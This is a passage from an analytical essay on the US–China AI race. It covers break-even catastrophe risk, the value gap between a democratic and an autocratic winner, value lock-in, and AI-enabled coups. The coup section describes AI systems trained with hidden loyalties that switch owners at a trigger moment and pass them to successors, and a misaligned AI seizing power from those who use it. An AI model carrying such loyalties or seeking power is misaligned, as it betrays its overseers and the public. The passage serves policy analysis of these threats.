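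Under Aschenbrenner's plan, a coalition of democracies would use its lead to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world and offer the peaceful benefits of AI to countries that complied. He says this worked for nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union and China had both tested bombs before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed in 1968. The treaty helped stop nuclear weapons from spreading further, but it left America's main rivals armed. A similar arrangement for AI might keep superintelligence away from small states and terrorists, which would be valuable, but still not give America control over China.

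### How a first win could become permanent

Past dictatorships ended partly because rulers died and the people who worked for them had aims of their own. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove both causes. They assume AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, but not superintelligence.

A permanent institution would first need to preserve its values exactly. It could store them as whole AI minds, which could handle new situations better than a written constitution can. Digital error correction and copies in many places would protect these minds for millions of years.

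The institution would also need staff who kept following those values. AI workers could replace people, but their values might drift as they learned. To check a difficult decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind and ask it what to do, or consult many copies and follow the majority. At the extreme, it could forbid any line of thought that might change its values.

Finally, it would have to deal with outsiders. An institution that already dominated the world could watch everybody else closely enough to stop them from making weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or leaving for space. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution could last for millions of years and plausibly trillions, unless it met aliens or ran out of resources.

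This argument is about what is possible, with little on how likely it is. It assumes that someone has solved alignment. More importantly for racing, it assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic power, or that most of the world's powers have agreed to set it up. It does not include the claim that the first country to build AGI would be in that position. Stable institutions could also protect good things, such as democratic decision-making or a ban on certain weapons.

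The first to reach advanced AI might gain a permanent advantage without dominating anyone. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* considers how people might divide up other star systems. Later trade might change who owns what, but the final division would depend heavily on the initial one. The essay gives a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion begins in the next ten years, and predicts that many new ways to make arrangements last will follow in quick succession. A country that was ahead then might permanently secure a larger share, while its rivals kept their smaller ones.

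### Adjusting the break-even risk

Suppose arriving first settles a share *k* of the outcome, and the rest turns out the same whoever arrives first. The value gap then shrinks from 1 − *v* to *k*(1 − *v*), so 1 − *k*(1 − *v*) replaces *v* in the break-even formula.

In the earlier example, racing raised the chance of winning from 60% to 90%, holding back carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, and *v* was 0.5. If *k* is 0.2, the value gap falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Holding back is worth 0.9 × 0.96 = 0.864, and racing is worth 0.99 if it avoids a catastrophe. The break-even risk falls from about 24% to about 13%, so the better chance of winning justifies about three extra percentage points of risk instead of 14. The table shows the break-even risk for other values.

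| Share of the outcome that arriving first settles (*k*) | *v* = 0.5 | *v* = 0 | *v* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 40% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 24% | 32% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 16% | 18% |

These figures hold if whatever the first arrival doesn't settle goes as well as it would under the preferred winner. If the unsettled part is worth 0.75, halfway between the values of the two winners' futures, the break-even risk for *v* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.2 is still about 13%.

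Nobody has measured *k*, and a single average can mislead. Suppose there is a 10% chance that arriving first settles everything and a 90% chance that it settles a tenth of the outcome. The average *k* is 0.19. But a rival's win is likely to be worst if control is permanent. If *v* is −1 in that case and 0.5 otherwise, the value gap is about 0.25, twice the result of averaging *k* and *v* separately and then combining them. The break-even risk is about 17% rather than 13%. So even someone who doubts that a first winner would dominate the world needs to estimate how likely that is.

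Doubts about first-mover advantage also make losing the race less frightening. Someone who thinks America couldn't use a lead to control China should expect China to have similar trouble controlling America, and so should see less risk in holding back. Likewise, opponents of racing can't easily warn that the winner will hold dangerous power over everyone while also arguing that any lead will soon disappear.

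Gwern's question is hard for a democracy partly because it would refuse to do some of the things that would preserve its lead. A dictatorship might be more willing to do them. Suppose again that a future neither side controls is worth 0.75, and that arriving first settles 20% of the outcome for the preferred actor but 60% for the rival. With *v* at 0.5, the break-even risk is about 17%. This strengthens the case for racing, but the result depends on how the rival would behave, and nuclear deterrence would restrain a ruthless winner too.

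Each side's beliefs about *k* also affect how dangerous the race is. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, each team's enmity is its own estimate of *k*(1 − *v*). If two teams came to believe that arriving first settles only half of the outcome instead of all of it, their enmity would halve. In the earlier example, where neither team knows how capable either one is, halving enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the risk of disaster from 50% to zero.

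## Would a democracy's win be better for the world than an autocracy's?

Racing teams act on their own estimates of how much better their win would be than a rival's, so the accuracy of those estimates matters a lot. Most of the argument is about the United States and China. Supporters of an American lead compare a future shaped by the United States with one shaped by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), and often treat the difference as obvious.

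The values test applies here because the question is how well each winner would use AI that it controls. Whether anyone will be able to control the AI affects the risk of catastrophe rather than *v*, as do differences in how carefully the two countries' developers work. Some people who fear AI catastrophe say the winner's nationality is irrelevant because nobody will be able to control the AI, but someone can think alignment will probably fail and still think that, if it succeeded, a Chinese win would be much worse than an American one.

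### How AI could make repression permanent

Dictators need other people to carry out their orders. Police officers can look the other way, informers can lie and soldiers can refuse to shoot. Anthropic argues that this dependence has always limited authoritarian rule and that powerful AI may end it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the same argument a few months earlier in *The Adolescence of Technology*, adding that people have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be, while an autocracy that ran on AI would have none.

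He describes several tools that could work together. An AI that could break into any computer system could read all the world's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never openly said so. A personal AI agent with years of information about someone could gradually change that person's opinions. If that failed, armed drones could follow every citizen. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* adds that a robotic army and police force could obey one leader perfectly, which would remove the threat of a coup from within the regime.

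Amodei ranks the CCP first among the actors to fear, because it combines strength in AI, autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second, ahead of AI companies such as his own.

Anthropic's main evidence is Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghur minority, where state security agencies have systematically used facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications. The company also says China's exports of this technology have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. This is good evidence that the Chinese state uses new tools of repression when it gets them, but it doesn't show that the tools make a regime permanent. The CCP crushed the 1989 Tiananmen protests with human soldiers and has ruled for 77 years without advanced AI, so relying on human enforcers hasn't been much of an obstacle to it. The case that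 a democracy's win would be much better therefore rests mainly on whether AI would remove whatever eventually changes or ends regimes.

Chinese leaders have changed their worldview several times in the past century, so it may be a mistake to judge the distant future by today's CCP. But Deng Xiaoping opened up the economy only after Mao Zedong had died. A ruler who used AI to preserve his values indefinitely, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, could prevent that kind of change. The strength of the objection therefore depends on whether power stays with people who age and die.

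AI could also change politics in ways nobody expects. Few people before the industrial revolution would have predicted mass democracy or the welfare state. If we can't predict either country's politics after a change that big, we should expect their governments to differ less, on average, than they do now.

### Would a secure dictatorship relax?

In a forum essay mentioned earlier, a non-American who works on international AI governance judges a CCP-led future mainly by how well people's lives would go in it, and addresses the common complaints about the CCP one by one.

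The first is the persecution of minorities. The writer expects nearly everyone in a CCP-led future, including digital people, to be culturally Han Chinese, so persecution in this century would affect a tiny share of all the lives ever lived. That reasoning is correct if only average welfare counts. But minorities might be so few partly because the government had assimilated them by force, and anyone who cares about rights will count that as part of the harm.

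The second complaint is about freedom. The writer suggests that a government polices speech because it fears losing power. If everyone knew that rebellion was impossible and small drones could stop any violence, the CCP might tolerate dissent it now suppresses. The writer isn't confident in this argument, since authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed once firmly in control, and free speech that can't change anything may not be worth much.

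Anthropic and Amodei expect nearly the opposite, and the disagreement is about why governments repress people. If governments repress out of fear of losing power, one that could never lose it would repress less. If the cost and reluctance of human enforcers are mainly what holds governments back, automation would increase repression. Some rulers may also want conformity for its own sake. A commenter in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* complains that Xi Jinping keeps banning "decadent" entertainment such as video games and boy bands, and tells young people that hardship builds character. Such entertainment hardly threatens the CCP's hold on power, so fear probably doesn't explain all of its controls.

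The third complaint is that central planning holds back innovation. The writer thinks superintelligence might plan an economy about as well as a market does, and would at least avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign that ended in mass famine. A reader objected that the future economy might also be much more complicated, so markets would still do better. This may not matter much for welfare, because an inefficient economy with superintelligence could still be extremely rich. Another reader pointed out that a ruler would need to give away only a small fraction of that wealth to make the world a very good place to live.

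The writer tentatively concludes that the average person in a CCP-led future would have a fairly good life. Present-day data give this some support. In the World Happiness Report, where people rate their lives from 0 to 10, China scores 5.9 and ranks 68th of 147 countries, while South Korea scores 6.0 and Taiwan 6.7. Taiwan shares much of China's cultural heritage but is a democracy. China's score is about 89% of Taiwan's, which would suggest a *v* of about 0.9 for someone who cares only about average welfare. This estimate is very crude, since Taiwan is also richer and a score of 0 doesn't mean the same as extinction. Still, it is hard to justify a large value gap based only on how satisfied Chinese people are today.

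### The loss of moral progress

The writer is more worried about what a CCP-led future would miss. The best futures may depend on moral ideas that hardly anyone holds yet, just as most people once gave little thought to the interests of peasants, women or animals. A society finds such ideas by letting people argue for strange ones. The writer expects the CCP to keep power in a few hands and to be worse at taking new ideas seriously, so people in a CCP-led future might live comfortably but never get most of what was possible.

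To show that democracies are better at this, the writer argues that most recent moral progress began in the West, that moral philosophy is stronger there, and that Western countries seem more likely to extend moral concern to animals. The writer also cites charitable giving, which is 1.44% of economic output in the United States and 0.03% in China, the lowest of 24 countries, but gives this comparison little weight because the two countries are so different.

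Readers criticized this evidence. One asked for sources on the state of moral philosophy, and the writer admitted that the claim was mostly an impression formed from news with a heavy Western slant. Another pointed to Mohism, an ancient Chinese school that judged actions by their consequences and taught equal concern for everyone, much as utilitarians do today. The essay itself mentions that a larger share of women worked in the Soviet Union than in Western countries at the time. Factory farming in the United States is terrible, and one reader thought China might switch to meat substitutes more easily because they are less of a political issue there.

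The argument may also be circular, because the writer counts utilitarianism and concern for the far future, both the writer's own views, as signs of moral progress. A reader replied that the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment is also more common in the West. But researchers who had surveyed people on this question then reported that about 16–19% of their Chinese respondents consistently endorsed extreme, eternal punishment, compared with about 10–14% of Americans. They had removed nearly two-thirds of their sample for inattention and other problems, so the difference could easily be noise. Even a real difference would describe ordinary people rather than whoever would control the AI.

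Aschenbrenner's version of the argument avoids the circularity. He says he believes in freedom and democracy "because I don't know what the right values are". On this view, democracy is better because elections, courts and a free press help a society notice and correct its mistakes, whatever its current values are. A commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* expects America to get a couple of chances to change direction radically before the long-term future is settled, and thinks China might get none.

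This is the best argument for a large value gap, but it depends on those institutions still working after the win. If one person or a small group controlled an American superintelligence, elections would correct very little, and we would have to compare the likely leaders instead of the institutions. Another of the essay's readers makes this point and says the most important questions would then be how the leaders prefer to make up their minds and whether they would use the technology to become wiser. Even if elections still worked, American voters would be correcting mistakes on behalf of billions of people who can't vote in them.

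### Repression at home and power abroad

Amodei accepts that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression by the CCP. A critic of his essay replies that autocracy is an internal feature of a country, and that Americans who want to know whether China threatens them should ask whether it is aggressive beyond its borders. This is a good reply to the self-interested argument for racing. But in the moral argument, everyone's interests count, including those of 1.4 billion Chinese citizens, for whom repression at home is most of the problem.

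Counting Chinese citizens doesn't necessarily make the value gap larger, though, because the CCP could repress its own people whoever wins. If American companies reach advanced AI first and Chinese ones get there seven months later, the CCP will still have the tools for repression. Amodei himself thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome in China. He also worries that several powers could each repress their own populations without conquering one another.

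An American win would help Chinese citizens only if America used it to restrain Beijing. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to use its lead to contain autocracies and limit their abuses, and wants democratic intelligence services to weaken them from inside. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still deter, they would strictly limit how much a coalition could force China to change. Amodei also proposes an international taboo on mass surveillance and mass propaganda by AI, and would treat the worst cases as crimes against humanity. Countries could try to establish that taboo without winning a race first.

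The rest of the value gap comes from how each winner would treat other countries. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that neither side is likely to get a big enough lead for its values to spread around the world by themselves, although many people assume the winner's values will. If the winner's values don't spread that way, a Chinese win might make repression easier for governments that already want it, but do little to democracies that don't.

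China has so far used force abroad less than America has. In online discussions, people from other countries point out that someone far from both is more likely to have been bombed by America than by China. Others reply that this may only reflect America's greater power, and that we don't know what China would do if it were stronger. China's threats against Taiwan and its treatment of Hong Kong are the best evidence that it would use more force. But its record of restraint is still some evidence to the contrary, and America's record doesn't suggest that a country with overwhelming power will leave others alone.

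There is similar doubt about how America would use AI on its own citizens. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, in February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a threat to the supply chain and banned it from government contracts. The company had refused to let the government use its AI for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control.

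### Who would share the wealth?

If AI does most of the work, people will no longer be able to live on their wages, and their lives will depend on who owns the AI and whether the owners share the wealth. This is the one issue that some people who distrust the CCP expect it to handle better than a democracy would.

One commenter in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* argues that for 50 years American growth has made the rich richer while working-class wages have stagnated, and that AI would continue the trend. In the commenter's view, the CCP keeps its capitalists under control and would be more willing to spread the gains. The commenter thinks equal distribution is at least 100 times as important as free speech.

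Another commenter agrees that Xi seems to believe in some socialist ideals, and mentions his campaigns against inequality and extreme poverty. But Xi has also criticized "welfarism", his term for generous state benefits that he thinks make people lazy. In recessions his government has preferred investing in strategic industries to helping consumers. The same commenter notes that Altman has long supported a universal basic income. That guarantees little, because nothing forces him to keep supporting it.

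People's political power may matter more than any leader's ideology. Governments look after citizens partly because they need workers, soldiers and taxpayers. Once AI can replace all three, a government might need another reason to look after them, and the fear of losing an election is one. One writer suspects that the CCP would still provide for its people, but would be more surprised if the United States let its people become greatly deprived than if the CCP did. This favors democracy as long as voters keep real power.

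Most people live in neither America nor China, and a system that shares its wealth at home may not share it abroad. A commenter who had talked to people in China found that they were usually confused about what a country could do other than put itself first, whereas "America First" is controversial among American intellectuals. Another argument is that America lets outsiders join, since nearly a million people a year become citizens, while foreigners can hardly ever become Chinese citizens, so an AI that served America's national interest would serve a more open nation. But the vast majority of people in Kenya or Peru will never become American citizens, so it is unclear how much this would help them.

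### What do people outside America think?

For *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted each of them to regulate AI effectively. The table gives the median country's answers.

| Power | Trust it | Don't trust it |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

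People in most of these places trust the United States more than China, but the difference is ten points, and more people distrust each country than trust it. The power they trust most isn't close to leading the race. Answers also varied widely by country. According to The Media Line's *Global Survey Shows Wide Gaps in Public Trust Toward AI Regulation*, majorities trusted the United States in Israel, Nigeria, India and Kenya. IT-Online reports that younger adults trusted China more than older adults did in 19 of the countries. It also reports that Pew surveyed people in the first half of 2025, before many events that have since shaped opinions.

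Pew asked about regulating AI, which is very different from using it to rule the world. People who liked a country were also more likely to trust it on AI, so the answers may mostly reflect the countries' reputations. They are weak evidence about the size of the value gap, but they suggest that people in other countries are less certain than Washington that an American win would be good for them.

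Xiao Qian, who helps run an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, describes a different contest in *Beyond the AI race* (China Daily, 2026). One vision of AI treats it as a strategic asset and uses export controls and alliances to decide who gets it, while a competing vision treats it as a global public good. Xiao associates China with the second, and mentions its new World AI Cooperation Organization and its promise of 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. If this is right, an American win would leave poorer countries dependent on whatever Washington chose to share.

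Five thousand places is very few, and China Daily is a state newspaper, so we should expect a flattering account. But many people in developing countries would probably care more about access to AI than about the ideology of the side that provided it. Export controls do deny advanced chips to some countries, and Chinese companies have let anyone download some of their best models. Anthropic said in May 2026 that Chinese developers seemed to be starting to keep their best models private, though Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 openly two months later.

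Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often talks to Chinese officials, gives a less flattering account of Chinese openness. In *China's AI Strategy*, published in Chinese in September 2025 and later translated, he recommends using subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. He wants China to take these markets quickly, at a loss if necessary, and compares the plan to Mao's strategy of winning the countryside before surrounding the cities. Free models can benefit poorer countries while also helping China gain power over them.

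Di doesn't expect a decisive winner. He compares the American pursuit of superintelligence to Daoists seeking immortality, and thinks the breakthrough may never come. He also fears that AI will divide humanity into a rich, healthy class that controls it and a poor, ignorant class that lives under its control in a carefully designed illusion. He would judge whether a country is really socialist by how far apart the lives of these two groups are, and he applies this test to every system, including what he calls a "sham form of socialism". By Di's test, neither a party elite that owned the AI nor a few American billionaires would be a good winner.

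Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), which introduces an interview with Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, describes nearly a decade of growing American pressure, from the restrictions on Huawei under the first Trump administration to reports that the second has considered banning Chinese AI models. A Chinese reader who accepts this account has good reason to expect an American win to be bad for China, and so would see a large value gap favoring a Chinese win. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, that gap makes the race more dangerous whether or not the account is fair.

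These writers can't tell us what most Chinese people would prefer, because censorship prevents anyone in China from arguing publicly that a CCP win would be bad for the country. Amodei notes that Chinese people have no voice in what their government does, and some of them probably agree with him.

### How the answer changes with moral outlook

People who agree on all these facts can still disagree widely about *v*. Someone who cares about average welfare might put it at 0.9, while someone who values freedom and political rights for their own sake might put it at 0.5 or lower. With the inputs from the earlier worked example, their break-even risks are about 13% and 24%.

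People who care most about the best reachable future need a different calculation. Suppose every future without a catastrophe is either decent or excellent, and an American win leads to an excellent future 30% of the time. The table shows *v* for two guesses about how often a Chinese win would lead to one.

| How many times better an excellent future is than a decent one | *v* if a Chinese win leads to one 10% of the time | *v* if a Chinese win leads to one 25% of the time |
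|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.83 |

As excellent futures become more valuable, *v* approaches the chance of an excellent future after a Chinese win divided by the chance after an American one. If excellent futures are 1,000 times better than decent ones, the break-even risk is about 29% in the first column and 15% in the second, and how well people would live in an ordinary CCP-led future makes almost no difference. This holds even if an excellent future is unlikely under any government. If the chances were only 2% after an American win and 1% after a Chinese one, *v* would still be about 0.52.

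The main question for someone with this outlook is therefore how many times likelier an American win is to lead to an excellent future, and the evidence for that number is mostly impressions about philosophy and history. The forum essay's writer is fairly confident that an American lead is better by their own values, but quite uncertain how much better. The figures also assume that arriving first determines the whole outcome. If it determines half, the 29% falls to about 19%.

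Another of the essay's readers thinks that the Chinese government is worse for people's welfare than most liberal democracies, but that raising global tensions to stop it from winning would do much more harm than good. These views are consistent, because at a *v* of 0.9, a race that increased the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 15% would be a mistake even though an American win would be the better outcome.

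## Would the winner keep the values that justified the race?

The main advantage of a democracy winning is that its institutions can correct mistakes, but winning could damage those institutions. If America or China won, the AI would take orders from particular people, such as a president, a general or a chief executive. Bauschard complains that Amodei expects AI to transform science and perhaps escape human control, yet assumes when writing about China that AI will remain an obedient tool of today's governments.

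The values test still applies, but to the people who end up in control instead of their country.

### How a small group could take power

The need for human enforcers limits elected leaders as well as dictators. A president who orders the army to close the legislature depends on officers and soldiers who can refuse, stall or tell a journalist. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this limit.

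The simplest way the winner could lose those values is by replacing people with AI. If AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials and obey whoever is at the top, few people are left who can refuse orders. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. An army might automate because robots are cheaper and its rival is automating too, and this check on the leader's power would be gone long before a leader took advantage of that.

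The systems might also have hidden loyalties. Someone with access to the training process could build an AI that serves its official owner until a particular moment and then serves somebody else. If AI helps design its successors, it could pass the loyalty to them. A hidden loyalty is easiest to keep in a system that few people are allowed to inspect. Outsiders could also hack a military's AI systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that this would be especially attractive to an enemy, because a successful attacker could take control of the weapons, not just disable them.

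Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest models. In the extreme case Davidson and his co-authors describe, one person directs millions of superintelligent systems that all help with the takeover. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups" by whoever controls a superintelligence. Exclusive access could also help with slower ways of taking power, such as propaganda, political strategy and finding loopholes in a constitution. These probably need less capable AI, and people may not recognize them as a coup until it is too late to stop them.

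Economic power could also concentrate, since accelerating growth widens a lead in wealth as well as in ability. A company or country that is a year ahead is about 7% richer when the economy doubles every ten years, and twice as rich when it doubles every year.

A coup could also lead to a catastrophe. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with the means to do so, and can't easily use people to keep it in check. A misaligned AI could then take power for itself. The break-even calculation should count this danger as part of the risk of catastrophe, not the value gap.

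### What racing adds

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence would undermine the democracy it is meant to protect. If superintelligence could defeat any rival's armed forces, the few people controlling it would have the same advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a successful coup far more likely.

The risk of a coup doesn't depend on AI overcoming nuclear deterrence. Citizens can't threaten their own government with nuclear retaliation, so a lead too small to control China could still be big enough for a coup in America. This is the worst combination for supporters of racing, because winning would endanger American democracy while changing little abroad.

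Racing also encourages secrecy. A secret project admits few people, so there are fewer inspectors to find a hidden loyalty, and lawmakers can't debate a project they haven't heard about. Katzke and Futerman expect that a country would build superintelligence during a race "quickly, in secret, and without public input". Sharing less looked like a fairly safe way to protect a lead when the only concern was catastrophe, but it also weakens these checks.

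Centralized projects create a similar conflict. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman recommended merging teams because a race between fewer teams is less dangerous. But competing developers can watch one another, and none of them has all the strongest models. A single national project would remove both safeguards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that spreading the technology widely isn't necessarily safe either, because powerful capabilities may be harder to monitor when many people have them.

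Amodei worries in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could become enormously powerful in the several years Congress can take to pass a law. A race leaves lawmakers even less time. It also gives a government a reason to claim emergency powers, since it can say the country's survival depends on winning. According to Lawfare, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened in February 2026 to use the Defense Production Act, which he said would let the government force Anthropic to supply its AI on the Pentagon's terms.

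### The limits Amodei wants

Amodei wants democracies to lead in AI, but he thinks they need protection from their own governments. AI tools take so few people to operate that a government could use them to get around the safeguards that normally stop it from turning its army and spies on its citizens. He says some of these safeguards are already eroding. Amodei would let democracies use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

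Amodei considers mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a country's own citizens entirely illegitimate. The US constitution may not be enough to prevent them, since he thinks the government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating it. Until now nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out most citizens' loyalties. He is less absolute about autonomous weapons, which could help defend a democracy. His main fear about them is that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

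*Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes specific laws. Autonomous weapons would have to respond to court orders and legislation, and judges or a legal panel might hold an off switch. The government could not use fully autonomous weapons against Americans or buy Americans' data from private companies for bulk analysis. Anyone facing a lawsuit or regulatory action by the government would have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

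Amodei also considers AI companies, including his own, a threat. They control large data centres, understand the models best and could manipulate tens or hundreds of millions of users. Much of what they would need to do to build an AI autocracy would be illegal, and they lack a state's legitimacy, but he points out that the East India Company acquired some of the powers of a state. He concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. He cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as one example of a check on companies. He has an obvious interest in people trusting it, though he says the industry should go further.

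His company also sells AI to the state he wants to restrain. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* noted that Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million and supplied its model Claude through Palantir, whose technology US immigration authorities use to track down migrants. The article accepted that this didn't fundamentally contradict his limits, but said his products could still help strengthen autocracy at home.

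### When a company says no

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons offers some evidence about whether such limits would hold. The Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon* reports that the dispute began in January 2026, when the Pentagon asked AI companies for unrestricted access to their models. On February 27, three days after Hegseth's threat, the government barred its contractors from using Claude.

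Court rulings were mixed. On August 27 a federal judge in California called the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk "illegal and baseless". She found it was retaliation for the company's public criticism, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel exclusion of Claude under a different, broader law. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reported that the California ruling appeared to remain in force.

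Encouragingly, a judge ruled against the president and the defence secretary on a question they said was vital to national security. But the limits on surveillance came from a contract, not a law. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, a member of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that Congress has left Americans dependent on what companies are willing to do for the government. If one company refuses, the government can look for another that won't. An officer's refusal has the same weakness, because it stops an order only if the replacements refuse too.

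The Pentagon argued that once it buys a technology, it should be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and that private suppliers shouldn't decide how. This is a reasonable position. Nobody elected Amodei, and a chief executive who could veto military operations would have a lot of unaccountable power. The Lawfare article argues that Congress should set the rules for military AI, instead of leaving them to either side.

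### Do checks and balances protect a democracy?

Supporters of an American lead reply that a democracy is much less likely than an autocracy to fall under one person's control. Aschenbrenner hopes to rely on "the wisdom of the Framers", who wrote the US constitution. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, also appeals to the division of power between the president, Congress and the courts. An American who wanted to rule alone would first have to defeat these institutions, which were designed to prevent it, whereas in China the party already controls the army, the courts and the press, and AI would only have to preserve that control.

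*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that concentrated power doesn't by itself show that anything terrible or permanent will follow. Anyone who predicts such an outcome must also explain why the usual ways of correcting abuses would fail.

Courts and legislatures have little force of their own. A ruling against a president takes effect because officials and officers obey it, even if the president would prefer that they didn't. If AI did those people's jobs and obeyed only the president, nobody would enforce the ruling.

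Katzke and Futerman answer that a superintelligence should put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, just as we might want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. Armed forces may not want to buy an AI like that. The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably worry about restricted software failing during a lawful mission. An AI that refused only unlawful orders would avoid this objection in principle, but in a crisis it might have to decide what was lawful when lawyers themselves disagreed.

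Katzke and Futerman suspect that effective limits on a superintelligence's controllers may be impossible, in which case a democracy could hope for "enlightened despotism" at best. That may be right if a superintelligence appears suddenly and has only one owner. It is less convincing if AI improves over several years in a country where several companies have strong models and people still do most of the government's work. A democracy would then have a real advantage over an autocracy, but it would have to pass safeguards before automating its army and civil service.

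### Adjusting the value gap

So far, a win by the preferred actor has had a value of 1, which assumes the winner keeps the values that made its supporters prefer it. Suppose it keeps them with probability *r*, and otherwise its win is worth *v*, the same as the rival's. The preferred win is then worth *r* + (1 − *r*)*v* on average, and the value gap shrinks from 1 − *v* to *r*(1 − *v*).

For example, if *r* is 0.8 and *v* is 0.5, the preferred win is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the value gap falls from 0.5 to 0.4. In the earlier example, racing raised the chance of winning from 60% to 90%, and holding back carried a 10% risk of catastrophe. Holding back is now worth 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.666, and, if there is no catastrophe, racing is worth 0.86. Racing therefore breaks even at a catastrophe risk of about 23%, down from 24%.

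This assumes that racing doesn't affect *r*. But if Katzke and Futerman are right, a winner that raced is less likely to stay democratic than one that held back. In the table, *r* stays at 80% for holding back and is lower for racing.

| Chance that the winner stays democratic if it raced | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 80% | 23% |
| 70% | 18% |
| 60% | 14% |
| 50% | 8% |

In the last row, the break-even risk is lower than the 10% risk of holding back, so racing would be a mistake even if it added no danger of catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, holding back leads to a win that stays democratic 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the time, compared with 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% for racing. With these inputs, racing helps only if the chance of staying democratic after racing is above about 53%.

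Nobody knows *r*, and 0.8 is only an illustration. It would be right if the country had a 2% chance of losing its democracy each year for 11 years and no risk after that. If the same annual risk lasted 50 years, *r* would be about 0.36. So a country that quickly found a reliable way to prevent AI-enabled coups would greatly increase the value of its win.

A captured winner might also be worse than the rival, since a single ruler might have even fewer restraints than the Chinese Communist Party. If *r* is 0.8 however the country wins, but a captured win is worth 0, the preferred win is worth 0.8 and the break-even risk is about 21%. But the rival might change for the better. If a Chinese win had a 10% chance of turning out as well as a win that stayed democratic, *v* would rise from 0.5 to 0.55.

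A race could also become safer if teams doubted their own side. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, enmity is the gap in value between a team's own win and the other team's win, as a share of the value of its own win. If two teams with enmity of 0.5 each came to think there was a 20% chance that their own win would turn out as badly as the other's, their enmity would fall to 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44. In the earlier example, where neither team knows how capable either team is, the risk of disaster would fall from 50% to about 44%.

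## Which matters more in a winner, safety competence or good values?

A winner that stays democratic can still build an AI that nobody controls. The calculations so far have used the same risk of catastrophe for both winners, who differ only in what they would do with an AI that obeyed them. But some people prefer a winner because it would be careful, and careful actors don't always have good values. A police state might run cautious laboratories while a free country lets its companies take large risks.

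### Scoring a winner

Let *d* be the chance that an actor causes a catastrophe if it wins, and let *g* be how good the future is if it doesn't. Since a catastrophe is worth 0:

Worth of a win = (1 − *d*) × *g*

The scale is the same as before, so a rival's *g* is the same quantity as *v* in the earlier calculations. Suppose a careful autocracy has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a future worth 0.5 if it avoids one, while a less careful democracy has a 30% chance and a future worth 1. These numbers are invented to show how the formula works.

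| Winner | Risk of catastrophe (*d*) | Value if there is none (*g*) | Survival test (1 − *d*) | Values test (1 − *d*) × *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful autocracy | 10% | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Less careful democracy | 30% | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Reckless democracy | 55% | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The less careful democracy is clearly better on the values test but clearly worse on the survival test. The two winners would tie on values if the democracy's risk rose to 55%.

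That threshold depends heavily on *g*. Someone who judges the autocracy only by average welfare and puts its *g* at 0.9 should prefer the autocracy once the democracy's risk exceeds 19%. At *g* = 0.2, the threshold is 82%.

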